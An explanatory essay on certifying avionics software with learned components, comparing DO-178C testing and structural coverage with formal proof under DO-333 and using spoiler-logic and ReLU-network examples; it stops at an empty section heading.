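# Can formal verification replace requirements-based testing and structural coverage in certifying avionics software with learned components?

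## How avionics software is certified and what changes when part of it is learned

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, such as flight controls, displays, navigation and collision warning. They rely heavily on software, which an aviation authority must accept before the aircraft enters service. Acceptance usually depends on testing. Engineers write down what the software must do, test it against each requirement, and then measure how much of the program the tests ran.

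Some developers now want to put neural networks into these systems. A neural network gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from code that somebody wrote, as in ordinary software. Critics argue that the usual tests and measurements reveal very little about such a component, and some propose mathematical proof instead.

### What the authority approves

The two main authorities here are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They assess software only as part of approving a type of aircraft, engine or propeller, or an item of equipment that meets a published technical standard.

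Certification of large aeroplanes starts from a general safety rule, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains. Engineers list the ways the aircraft's systems could fail, grade each of these "failure conditions" by the severity of its effect, and show that the most severe are the least likely. A catastrophic failure condition must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it.

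Engineers can estimate how likely a valve or a wire is to fail, but software doesn't wear out, and its errors are present from the day somebody writes it. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide from NASA, the FAA and industry, point out that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software. The FAA grants that testing every possible input may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, and accepts "development assurance" instead, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous that work has to be.

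DO-178C is the guidance for certifying avionics software. The American standards body RTCA published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. Neither is law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls DO-178C an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, though a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) says the same and adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and that EASA approves it product by product. A manufacturer may therefore propose proof in place of tests, but it has to persuade the authority that the proof gives as much assurance.

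The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the software level, which is based on the severity of the failure condition. The table combines the FAA's severity classes, the coverage criteria (explained below) from Hayhurst and colleagues, and the number of objectives given by Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools.

| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Objectives | Structural coverage |
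| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aeroplane | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | Statement, decision, MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | Statement, decision |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | Statement |
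| D | Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | order of 10⁻³ or less | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | 0 | None |

The probabilities apply to the failure condition, not to the code, so nobody calculates that a level A program goes wrong once in a billion hours. Rapita's table heads that column "failure rate", which can be misread as a rate for the software. Level A has only slightly more objectives than level B, but people who did not develop the item must verify 33 objectives at level A, compared with 21 at level B.

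### One requirement, from the aircraft down to a test

An invented example shows what the work consists of. Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after landing to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could crash. The engineers write, in order:

- System requirement SYS-7: the ground spoilers shall extend automatically after touchdown, and never in flight.
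- High-level requirement HLR-12: when the crew has armed the spoilers and the aircraft is on the ground, the software shall command extension.
- Low-level requirement LLR-12.3: set `extend` to true if `armed` is true and either `on_wheels` is true or wheel speed is above 60 knots; otherwise set it to false.

A programmer turns the last of these into code:

```
extend := false;
if armed and (on_wheels or wheel_speed > 60.0) then
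   extend := true;
end if;
```

Meanwhile, a tester writes test TC-88 from the same low-level requirement. Its inputs are armed, no weight on the wheels, and a wheel speed of 61 knots, and the expected result is true. Other tests set the speed to exactly 60 and to 59, since errors tend to occur at the edges of a range. This is requirements-based testing. The tester must work from the requirement without using the code's structure, because someone who writes tests from the code can easily mistake what the program does for what it should do.

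Traceability is the record that links these items. An auditor can follow it from SYS-7 down to the code and TC-88, or from any line of code back up to the requirement that justifies it.

*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, by Sun, Brain and colleagues at Oxford, Altran, Rolls-Royce and Rapita, estimates that testing against low-level requirements takes about two days per function. A project of 250,000 lines, with 25 lines to a function, would therefore take 20,000 days. The paper equates this to 50 person-years, but the figure is closer to 90 after allowing for ordinary weekends and holidays. The paper also reports a general view in the industry that this testing has relatively little value, which helps explain why engineers were looking for alternatives before neural networks became a consideration.

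Suppose the programmer added `or maintenance_mode` to the condition, to move the spoilers in the hangar, and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions a maintenance mode, so no test switches it on, every test passes, and the aircraft flies with a hidden way to raise its spoilers. Behaviour outside every requirement is called unintended behaviour, and structural coverage analysis exists largely to expose it. Engineers run the requirements-based tests, record which parts of the program the tests exercised, and ask why the rest is there.

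Coverage is thus a measure, not a kind of testing, and Hayhurst and colleagues warn that phrases like "MC/DC testing" can do more harm than good. When coverage is incomplete, engineers should go back to the requirements rather than write a test aimed at the unexercised code. If a requirement is missing, they add it and test it; if the code is unneeded, they delete it.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

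DO-178C has three main criteria for how thoroughly tests must exercise the code, and they depend on the terms "condition" and "decision". A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it, such as `armed` or `wheel_speed > 60.0`. A decision is the whole expression built from conditions. The spoiler code has one decision with three conditions.

Statement coverage means that the tests have executed every statement at least once. For the spoiler code, one test is enough if the decision comes out true. Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Tests can meet both criteria and still miss many errors. For example, one test could have the spoilers armed and weight on the wheels, and the other could differ only in that the spoilers are not armed. These tests achieve decision coverage, but a faulty program that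 checked `armed` and not the weight on the wheels would pass both.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap. The tests must make each condition both true and false, and must show that changing that condition alone changes the outcome. Four tests achieve this for the spoilers.

| Test | `armed` | `on_wheels` | speed above 60 | `extend` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
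| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `armed` and have opposite outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for `on_wheels`, and of tests 3 and 4 for the wheel speed. If the forgotten `maintenance_mode` were still in the code, MC/DC would need another such pair for that condition. Tests written from the requirements would not include one, so the coverage analysis would reveal the leftover condition.

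A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small with three conditions, at four tests versus eight. With 36 conditions, the minimum for MC/DC is generally 37 tests, while testing every combination takes roughly 69 billion, or about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Decisions of that size are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five level A units from 1995. Of about 20,000 expressions, more than 16,000 had a single condition, and two had 36 or more.

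### What a neural network is

Suppose the same aircraft also needs to estimate how much runway it will use to stop, given its speed, mass, brake temperature and how wet the runway is. Engineers could write a formula and trace it to requirements, as they do for the rest of the software, or they could train a neural network to make the estimate.

A neural network consists of layers of small identical units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results together with one more constant, and passes on either the sum or zero, whichever is larger:

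output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Taking the larger of zero and the sum is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The numbers w and b are the weights. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer usually outputs its sums without applying ReLU.

A neural network small enough to check by hand can compute the absolute difference between two numbers, x and y. One of its two units computes max(0, x − y), the other computes max(0, y − x), and the last layer adds the results. For x = 3 and y = 7, the units produce 0 and 4, so the network outputs 4. Changing a single weight so that the last layer subtracts the second unit's result makes the network compute x − y instead, and the output for the same inputs becomes −4.

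The program that runs the network is the same in both cases:

```
for each layer:
   for each unit in the layer:
      sum := constant of this unit
      for each input of this unit:
         sum := sum + weight * input
      if sum < 0 and this is not the last layer then
         sum := 0
      end if
      output of this unit := sum
```

These few lines of code will run any network of this kind, whether it estimates stopping distances or steers around other aircraft. Only the table of weights that the loop reads is different.

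The weights in a real network are set by training, not by hand. They start out more or less arbitrary. A training program runs the network on an example with a known right answer (here, a recorded or simulated landing), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this for all the examples, usually many times. Engineers then freeze the weights and install the network. It is now a learned component, meaning a part of the system whose behaviour was fixed by training.

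A frozen network is as repeatable as any other program, giving the same output every time for the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, lists unrepeatable outputs among the reasons DO-178C breaks down for AI. That objection applies to systems that choose their outputs by random sampling, as chatbots commonly do, but not to the networks discussed here. The paper's other objection does apply to them. The requirements document does not specify the weights, and there is no low-level design between the two to trace. LLR-12.3 accounts for every word of the spoiler code, but no comparable sentence explains why one weight among thousands should be −0.38.

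If the training data includes no landings on ice, the network will still produce a stopping distance for an icy runway, with no sign that it is a guess. Engineers therefore have to state an operational design domain, the conditions and input ranges in which the component is meant to work. This might be speeds up to 170 knots, masses between 45 and 80 tonnes, and runways that are dry or wet but not icy. Makers of self-driving cars describe this domain through driving scenarios. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes building it from the input parameters and the categories of data that the component can encounter in operation. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on deriving the learned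 component's domain from assumptions about the whole system, getting from that domain to the network, and keeping these steps traceable.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, we can prove that the two-unit network that adds its units never outputs more than 10 when both inputs, x and y, lie between 0 and 10. If x is at least as large as y, the second unit gives zero and the output is x − y, which cannot exceed 10. If y is larger, the first unit gives zero and the output is y − x, which cannot exceed 10 either. These two cases cover every pair of inputs in the range, whereas a test campaign would try only some of them.

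A verifier is a tool that attempts such a proof or returns an input that breaks the property. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. A tool can be sound without being complete. For example, a crude one might look at the two units separately, find that each lies between 0 and 10, and correctly conclude that their sum lies between 0 and 20, but fail to prove the true limit of 10. Soundness is essential for certification because an unsound verifier can produce a false certificate, whereas an incomplete one may leave a question open and create more work for the engineers. Complete verifiers can be hard to scale. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance in which no existing tool was both complete and scalable.

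DO-178C already provides for proof of ordinary code through its formal methods supplement, DO-333. Learned components are the subject of a separate joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE, ED-324/ARP6983.

### What "substitute" could mean

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the software verifier of that name, reports that safety standards including DO-178C increasingly recognise formal verification as a means of compliance. This claim has at least three possible meanings, and people who argue about proof and neural networks often switch between them.

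The most modest claim is that proof can replace tests of stated requirements. Suppose the estimated stopping distance must never be below 400 metres when the aircraft is moving faster than 120 knots. Tests would check this for a number of landings, while a proof would cover every landing in the operational design domain, if engineers can write the requirement as mathematics and the proof is about the network used in flight.

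Replacing structural coverage takes more than proving that the network meets its requirements, because coverage analysis is meant to find what the requirements left out. A network proved to have the 400-metre property could still give absurdly long distances in light rain, or its estimate could jump about when the brakes warm by a degree. Proofs could replace coverage analysis only if the proved properties constrained the network tightly enough to rule out unintended behaviour, or if other evidence addressed the behaviour they still allowed.

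The FAA's safety rule makes it hard to imagine an authority accepting proof as the only evidence for certification, even for conventional software. An applicant's analysis has to consider failures with a common cause, damage from outside the system, mistakes by crew and maintenance staff, and errors in the requirements. A theorem about a network's outputs takes the requirement as given, so the proof will still succeed if the requirement's figure of 400 metres is wrong.

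## What the standards say testing is for and where proof may already replace it

DO-178C groups its objectives into tables. Testing the finished program against its requirements falls under Table A-6, while structural coverage falls under Table A-7, which concerns whether the verification was thorough enough. Someone who proves that a program meets a requirement has done work that belongs under Table A-6, but still has to show that the verification was thorough.

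### What structural coverage can find

A missing requirement is only one possible cause of a gap in coverage. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues, members of the group that drafted the rules on proof, also list forgotten tests, dead code (there by mistake) and deactivated code (left in on purpose, for example for another version of the aircraft). In the slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, Joyce (2011), another member of the group, adds exception-handling code and code written to guard against errors elsewhere. A gap in coverage is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself mean that the program is faulty.

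Full coverage doesn't mean that the program is correct, either. Suppose the programmer of the spoiler code typed 65 knots instead of the required 60, and the tests used speeds of 50 and 70. All four MC/DC tests would pass and coverage would be complete, but at 62 knots, with no weight on the wheels, the armed spoilers would stay down.

Coverage also reveals a missing requirement only if somebody has written code for it, as with the forgotten `maintenance_mode`. If everyone forgot that the spoilers should retract when the pilot applies full power to take off again, there would be no code for this case, and so no untested code to reveal the omission.

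Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that nobody had attributed a death to wrongly implemented software requirements since the previous edition, DO-178B, came out in 1992. They add that errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code. The safety record is good for the process as a whole, but it doesn't show how much coverage contributed. Both findings suggest a limit on how much proofs about code could improve that record.

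### How DO-333 allows proof in place of tests

Under DO-178B, a company could propose proof as an "alternative method", but Joyce explains that it then bore the whole burden of persuading the authority. One complaint to the standards bodies was that there were no objective criteria for judging a project that used proof. RTCA and EUROCAE set up a subgroup to deal with such complaints, with members from organizations including Airbus, Dassault Aviation, NASA, the FAA and EASA. The subgroup produced DO-333, which RTCA published as *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011).

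DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. A model is formal if its notation has exact, mathematically defined rules of form and meaning. Program code can qualify, and so can a requirement in logical notation. The low-level requirement for the spoilers could become a "contract", a statement of what a function must deliver for given inputs:

```
for all values of the inputs:
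   extend = armed and (on_wheels or wheel_speed > 60.0)
```

A verifier that checked the code against this contract would catch the programmer's incorrect value of 65 and could return a speed of 62 knots as a counterexample.

The analysis also has to be sound. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so a sound tool has to give up full automation, work on only some programs, or sometimes fail to confirm a correct program.

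DO-333 covers three families of methods, which make this trade differently. Deductive tools try to prove that each function meets its contract and sometimes need a person's help. Model checkers explore every state that a model can reach and may run out of time or memory. Tools based on abstract interpretation calculate with ranges of values instead of single values. They always finish, but they can raise false alarms. Some popular tools check only a limited number of steps from the start of a program's execution. They are good at finding errors but can't prove that later steps are free of them, so they don't meet the soundness rule for the program as a whole.

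Engineers must also show that the formal version of a requirement or program is "conservative", meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is true of the original. Joyce gives the example of a power controller with three inputs. If an engineer simplifies the model by leaving out one input, there may be a sound proof that the power stays off in the model until a particular command arrives, even though the omitted input can switch it on in the real controller. Joyce also worried that nobody had settled what evidence would be acceptable to show that a model is conservative.

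### Four conditions in place of coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised, so it doesn't apply to a proof, which runs no tests. Brown and colleagues, describing a draft of the supplement, explain how its writers started from the purposes of coverage and wrote four conditions to serve them. Moy and Ledinot list the same four conditions for the published version.

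First, the verification must fully cover each requirement. A proof does this for the requirement it addresses, but the result depends on its assumptions. For example, if the proof assumes wheel speed is between 0 and 250 knots, engineers have to justify that range.

The requirements must also be complete, meaning that the engineers have specified the required output for every input condition and the input conditions that call for each output. The spoiler contract meets this condition because its equals sign fixes `extend` for every combination of inputs. A weaker requirement might state only that `extend` shall be true if the spoilers are armed and there is weight on the wheels. A verifier would prove that the code meets this requirement even with `maintenance_mode` still in it, because the requirement doesn't specify when `extend` must be false. The same code would fail the full contract,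 and the verifier would return a case in which the maintenance setting raises the spoilers.

Finding unintended behaviour thus depends mostly on whether the requirements are complete. Moy and Ledinot describe how engineers can check this by confirming that the cases in a contract don't overlap, that together they cover all inputs, and that each case mentions every output, and then reviewing the contracts by hand. No formal method can find every requirement that people failed to think of, such as retracting the spoilers at full power. In the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, engineers who can't demonstrate completeness have to go back to structural coverage.

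The third condition is no unintended data flow, meaning no output depends on an input the design doesn't allow for. A tool can list every variable that influences `extend`, and an engineer who found `maintenance_mode` on the list would know something was wrong.

Finally, there must be no dead or unexplained code. DO-333 doesn't accept formal analysis for checking this and calls for a review or another kind of analysis. According to Moy and Ledinot, any practical formal tool for finding such code would miss some of it and so be unsound. If the other conditions hold, the review is manageable because the proofs have already compared all the code that can run with a complete set of requirements, so reviewers mainly need to look for code that can never run.

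Joyce was less confident. Engineers did not commonly use formal methods to detect unintended functions, and some members of the subgroup couldn't see a practical way to do it with the tools of 2011. Joyce warned that without a real substitute for coverage analysis, a company might have to do almost as much testing as before.

The drafters also concluded that a company could establish coverage of a software component by proof or by testing, but that mixing the two within one component was not yet practical. *Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof* later proposed a single notion of coverage for projects that fully combine proof and testing.

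### The tests that remain

Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to remain the main way of verifying the compiled program that runs on the aircraft. Most proofs are about source code, which a compiler translates into machine code. To get certification credit for such a proof, a company must show that the translation preserved the proved properties. Rapita Systems points out that at level A, the company must also verify any code the compiler adds.

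Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests a way to check that the compiler has translated the program correctly. Moy manages SPARK, a commercial language and toolset for proving programs, at the software company AdaCore. Engineers run the integration tests, which exercise the functions together, with the contracts checked during execution. If the compiler had distorted the program, some contract would very probably fail. The engineers then repeat the tests with the checks switched off and compare the outputs. So even a project that proves every function still relies on tests to connect the proofs to the machine code. The alternative is a compiler with its own proof of correctness, such as CompCert, which Urban and Miné list among the tools at Airbus.

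Tests also cover what a proof about source code leaves out. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, an early paper on a proof tool called Caveat, assigns timing and hardware access to integration testing on the target computer. Airbus can calculate some of these quantities instead, using sound tools on the machine code to find the longest possible execution time and the largest possible stack memory use.

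A company may also try to prove properties of the machine code directly. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that the objectives for verifying that code then stay the same, but an extra objective on the use of the formal method applies in the table on verifying the verification. The paper is unofficial and comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE.

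The standards establish what an applicant may propose and on what terms, but we can learn whether proof works well in practice only from companies that have tried it.

### What Airbus and Dassault Aviation did

Airbus has been integrating formal verification tools into its avionics development since 2001, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris report in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that proof replaced unit testing in an early case, a critical application on the A380 airliner, and that only the design phase and the checking of units had to change. A "unit" here is a small piece of a program, such as a single function, not a unit of a neural network. DO-178B still applied at the time, and Joyce notes that persuading the authorities was apparently not trivial.

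Airbus calls the method unit proof, and Moy and Ledinot describe it in a paper co-written with an Airbus specialist. An engineer writes the low-level requirements for each function as a contract and lists the data that may flow between its inputs and outputs. A programmer then writes the function in C. A proof tool extracts the actual data flow from the code, and the engineer compares that flow with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the function meets its contract.

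Airbus used unit proof on parts of the critical software of the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Unit proof replaced unit tests for both normal and abnormal inputs, except tests for run-time errors such as numerical overflow. The high-level requirements stayed in ordinary language, and Airbus still tested the integrated software.

To show that the contracts were complete, the Airbus engineers used the proof tool to check that each one specified some behaviour for every possible input. They then checked by hand that it gave the value of each output under each condition. Once these contracts were proved, no reachable code could affect a function's results in a way the requirements didn't describe.

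Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort than unit testing, even counting the added work on the compiler's output, mainly because engineers can repeat the proofs automatically when they maintain the software. They don't quantify the saving at Airbus.

How much a company saves depends heavily on how many proofs the tool can complete on its own. Correnson, who works on the proof tool Frama-C at the French research institute CEA, shows that in 2011 the tool completed fewer than half of the proofs in a set of four benchmarks. After the developers added a simplification step in 2012, it proved 229 of 230 statements. Urban and Miné cite a later figure from Airbus, where 95% of unit proofs were automatic and people helped with the rest.

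Dassault Aviation used proof for a different purpose, to check that abnormal inputs to the flight control software of its Falcon business jets could not violate a few hundred internal assumptions. Most of these assumptions limited a value to a range. A tool had generated the software from graphical models, in pieces of about 50,000 lines. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assumptions, and deductive tools proved the others.

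An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis, which then saved about a month of work on each release, so it produced a net saving only from the second release onward. Moy and Ledinot present this as an experiment in replacing robustness tests, but they explain that Dassault had never tested these assumptions because such tests were costly and inconclusive. The proof replaced engineers' manual reasoning about the model, so Airbus is the better precedent for replacing tests.

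These accounts come from the companies and their tool suppliers. They mostly describe effort and do not directly compare the errors that proof and testing would find in the same software. Adoption was slow at first. Moy wrote in 2017 that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, and blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* illustrates its use with three worked examples on a flight guidance system, but these do not amount to a complete certification effort. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues later described the techniques at Airbus as ready for large-scale industrial use.

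### Can a neural network meet the four conditions?

Urban and Miné treat this avionics practice as the standard that verification of learned components should aim for. The established methods they describe and the four conditions were made for conventional software, but we can still ask whether the network that estimates stopping distance could meet each condition.

A network can in principle meet the first condition, full coverage of each requirement, if a sound verifier proves the 400-metre requirement over the whole operational design domain. Engineers would still have to justify the proof's assumptions, including that the aircraft never relies on the network outside that domain, and show that the proof accounts for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Whether such a proof is feasible depends on the size of the network.

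Completeness is much harder, because it requires the engineers to have specified the right output for every input. The 400-metre requirement applies only above 120 knots, and even there it permits an estimate of 40 kilometres. A second requirement, that the estimate is always between 0 and 5,000 metres, would cover every input. A mechanical check that the output appears in each case would then succeed, although the two requirements would still allow thousands of wrong answers. The Airbus engineers went beyond that check and wrote contracts that gave the value of each output, so a proof could rule out anything unintended.

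Engineers can make the requirements for the network nearly as tight by demanding that its estimate always stay within, say, 5% of the distance given by a trusted physical model. This specifies the output for every input to within that tolerance. It works only if they already have a trustworthy answer for every combination of speed, mass, brake temperature and runway condition, and want the network because it is faster or uses less memory. Some collision-avoidance networks meet this condition because they imitate an existing lookup table, which can serve as a complete specification. If the engineers trained the network on recorded landings because no adequate formula exists, they have no reference for conditions those landings don't cover, and the requirements will have gaps where they rely on the network to generalise.

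Treating the weights as the low-level requirements would move the problem up a level without solving it. The requirement would be to compute the output of this particular network with these particular weights. That specifies an exact output for every input, and engineers could prove that the code computes it. But DO-178C also requires the low-level requirements to comply with the high-level ones, and the high-level requirement is about stopping distances, so the gap would now lie between the two levels of requirements. Requirements that don't follow directly from a higher one need their own justification, and Brown and colleagues point out that formal methods can't supply it. People have to supply it by review, and a reviewer can't judge whether an individual weight is right.

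This network easily meets the data flow condition, since its estimate is supposed to depend on all four inputs and does. But we learn little from that, because a list of dependencies can't show whether the estimate depends on the inputs sensibly, for example whether warmer brakes ever shorten it when they should lengthen it. If the network had a second output that ought to ignore brake temperature, the usual connections between its layers would probably create a dependence anyway. The engineers would then have to remove connections or prove that the effect is negligible.

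The short loop that runs the network contains no dead or unexplained code, and a reviewer could confirm this in minutes. Among the weights, the closest equivalent to dead code is a unit that outputs zero everywhere in the operational design domain. A verifier may be able to find such units, but they are harmless because any bad estimate comes from units that do contribute. Reviewers of conventional software can concentrate on code that never runs, since complete requirements already account for the code that does. Without complete requirements, they would also have to read the active weights to account for them.

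DO-333 is therefore a reasonable model for replacing tests of a particular requirement on a network, if engineers can state the requirement mathematically and a sound verifier can prove it. It supports replacing structural coverage only for networks with something close to a complete specification. For other networks, the draft's fallback was to measure structural coverage, but a single landing would probably execute every statement in the loop.

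## The argument that tracing and code coverage cannot assure a neural network

Aviation engineers have argued that the two usual checks for unintended behaviour, requirements tracing and structural coverage, do not work on a neural network. Nobody can trace the network's weights to requirements, and almost any test covers the code that runs it. If a single landing can execute every statement in that code, an engineer learns very little about the network from a report of full coverage.

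### Where the argument comes from

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body based at Texas A&M University, set out the argument after a project with engineers from the FAA, NASA and eight companies, including Airbus and Boeing. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) explains that avionics engineers claim that finished software meets its requirements and does nothing else. To support both claims, they need tests based on the requirements and a design open enough for people to match each part of it to a requirement. A neural network's design is not open enough for this. AVSI concluded that the existing guidance should still apply to neural networks, but called it "necessary but insufficient".

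A year later, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a "statement of concerns" about certifying machine learning, issued as SAE's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021). EUROCAE describes it as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for this purpose. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer state the conclusion of AVSI and the committee more mildly, saying that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

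These sources are not fully independent. An engineer from Collins Aerospace chaired AVSI's project, and Cofer also works there. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, but anyone can check the steps of the argument.

### Weights that trace to no requirement

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) points out that traceability helps engineers find mistakes in both directions. Code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody wanted, and somebody may have forgotten to implement a requirement that traces to no code.

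Neither tracing nor code coverage works on a neural network's weights. AVSI notes that engineers can extract all of a network's weights and connections, but these don't describe the intended behaviour. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, goes further and calls the traceability objectives irrelevant, because neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that trace to specific requirements.

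Aravantinos and Diehl see a deeper reason for this. Low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them. If engineers could describe how to recognize a pedestrian in that much detail, they could write the program by hand and wouldn't need a network. This reasoning is strongest for camera images and weaker for a network that imitates an existing formula or table, although even a formula or table doesn't explain any individual weight.

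Aravantinos and Diehl reject the idea of using a tool to automatically link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, because a reviewer who followed the link still wouldn't understand what the weight was for.

### Code that almost any test covers

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that standard coverage criteria suit traditional software, whose behaviour depends on its branches, but not a neural network, whose code has very few branches and whose behaviour depends on its weights. They cite an earlier finding that one randomly picked input was enough to reach 100% code coverage.

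A company can therefore meet DO-178C's coverage objectives for a network with almost no effort. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that the result is not representative, and that engineers would need another way to detect unintended behaviour and show that the tests are thorough.

Coverage could still reveal a forgotten `maintenance_mode` branch in the loop. But the loop processes every weight with the same few instructions, so nothing in the table of weights can show up as unexecuted code. Cofer concludes that coverage can't detect unintended behaviour in a network, missing requirements or insufficient data.

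### A network that passes its tests and breaks its requirement

A small invented network shows how this can happen. Suppose its input x is the position of a lever, from 0 to 1, and it should simply pass that number on. A safety requirement states that the output must be at most 1.2. Writing r(z) for max(0, z), the ReLU operation, the network computes:

f(x) = x + 100r(x − 0.60) − 200r(x − 0.61) + 100r(x − 0.62)

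The engineers test it at four positions.

| x | r(x − 0.60) | r(x − 0.61) | r(x − 0.62) | f(x) | At most 1.2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 | Yes |

Every output meets the requirement and exactly matches the intended value. Up to x = 0.60, all three ReLUs give zero. From x = 0.62 upwards, their terms cancel out. At x = 1, for example, the terms are 40, −78 and 38.

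Between 0.60 and 0.62, the ReLU terms don't cancel. At 0.61, only the first ReLU is on, and it adds 100 × 0.01 = 1, so f(0.61) = 1.61. The output rises along the line 101x − 60 to this peak, then falls along the line 62 − 99x. It exceeds 1.2 between about x = 0.6059 and x = 0.6141, so the network violates its requirement on an interval about 0.008 wide.

A test at a random position has about a 0.82% chance of landing in that interval, so the chance that 100 such tests all miss it is 0.9918¹⁰⁰, or about 44%. Evenly spaced tests can miss it every time. With tests at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, all 51 results are exactly right because the whole spike fits between 0.60 and 0.62.

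The original four tests nevertheless achieve full coverage. The formula is a single line of arithmetic that calls this function three times:

```
function r(z):
   if z > 0 then
      return z
   else
      return 0
   end if
```

The tests at 0.3 and 0.9 together execute every statement and exercise both outcomes of the decision. They also switch each of the three ReLUs both on and off, so an engineer who counted units instead of statements would find no gap either.

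MC/DC adds nothing here because the decision has only one condition, `z > 0`, so any two tests with opposite outcomes satisfy MC/DC. For code like this, level A requires the same coverage as level B.

The general loop shown earlier does contain a decision with two conditions, `sum < 0 and this is not the last layer`. MC/DC would require a test in which the last layer's sum is negative. This network's output is never below zero, so the coverage analysis would report a gap. But the gap results only from how the programmer wrote the loop, and handling the last layer separately would remove it without removing the spike.

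A programmer could also produce the spike with ordinary code:

```
y := x
if x > 0.60 and x < 0.62 then
   y := x + 1 - 100 * abs(x - 0.61)
end if
```

This program gives the same output as the network for every x, but the four tests never execute the line inside the `if`. Statement coverage would be incomplete, and the engineers would ask which requirement called for special treatment between 0.60 and 0.62. Coverage exposes the spike in this program because the spike has its own branch, whereas in the network it comes from arithmetic that every test executes. Arithmetic in conventional code can hide mistakes too, but a reviewer can compare it with the requirement it came from.

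A more complete requirement would make testing more likely to find the failure, but it would not change the coverage report. If the output had to stay within 0.05 of x, the network would fail on an interval 0.019 wide, and 100 random tests would miss that interval only about 15% of the time, though the original four tests would still pass.

The example has so few weights that a careful reader can spot the spike in the formula, which isn't possible with thousands of weights. It also has only one input, so testing can make up for the failure of coverage, as about 560 random tests would find the spike with 99% probability. But testing four inputs at intervals of 0.008 of their range would take about 250 million tests, and the engineers wouldn't know in advance how narrow a spike might be. AVSI reports that trained networks can react wrongly to slight changes in their inputs, but an artificial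 example can't show how often training produces a spike like this one.

The argument is therefore strongest against using coverage as evidence that the testing was thorough. Tests of stated requirements are still useful, since a test at 0.61 would have revealed the fault. The argument also doesn't establish that proof can replace coverage, although a sound verifier could not have proved this requirement true.

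### Using the existing guidance at lower levels

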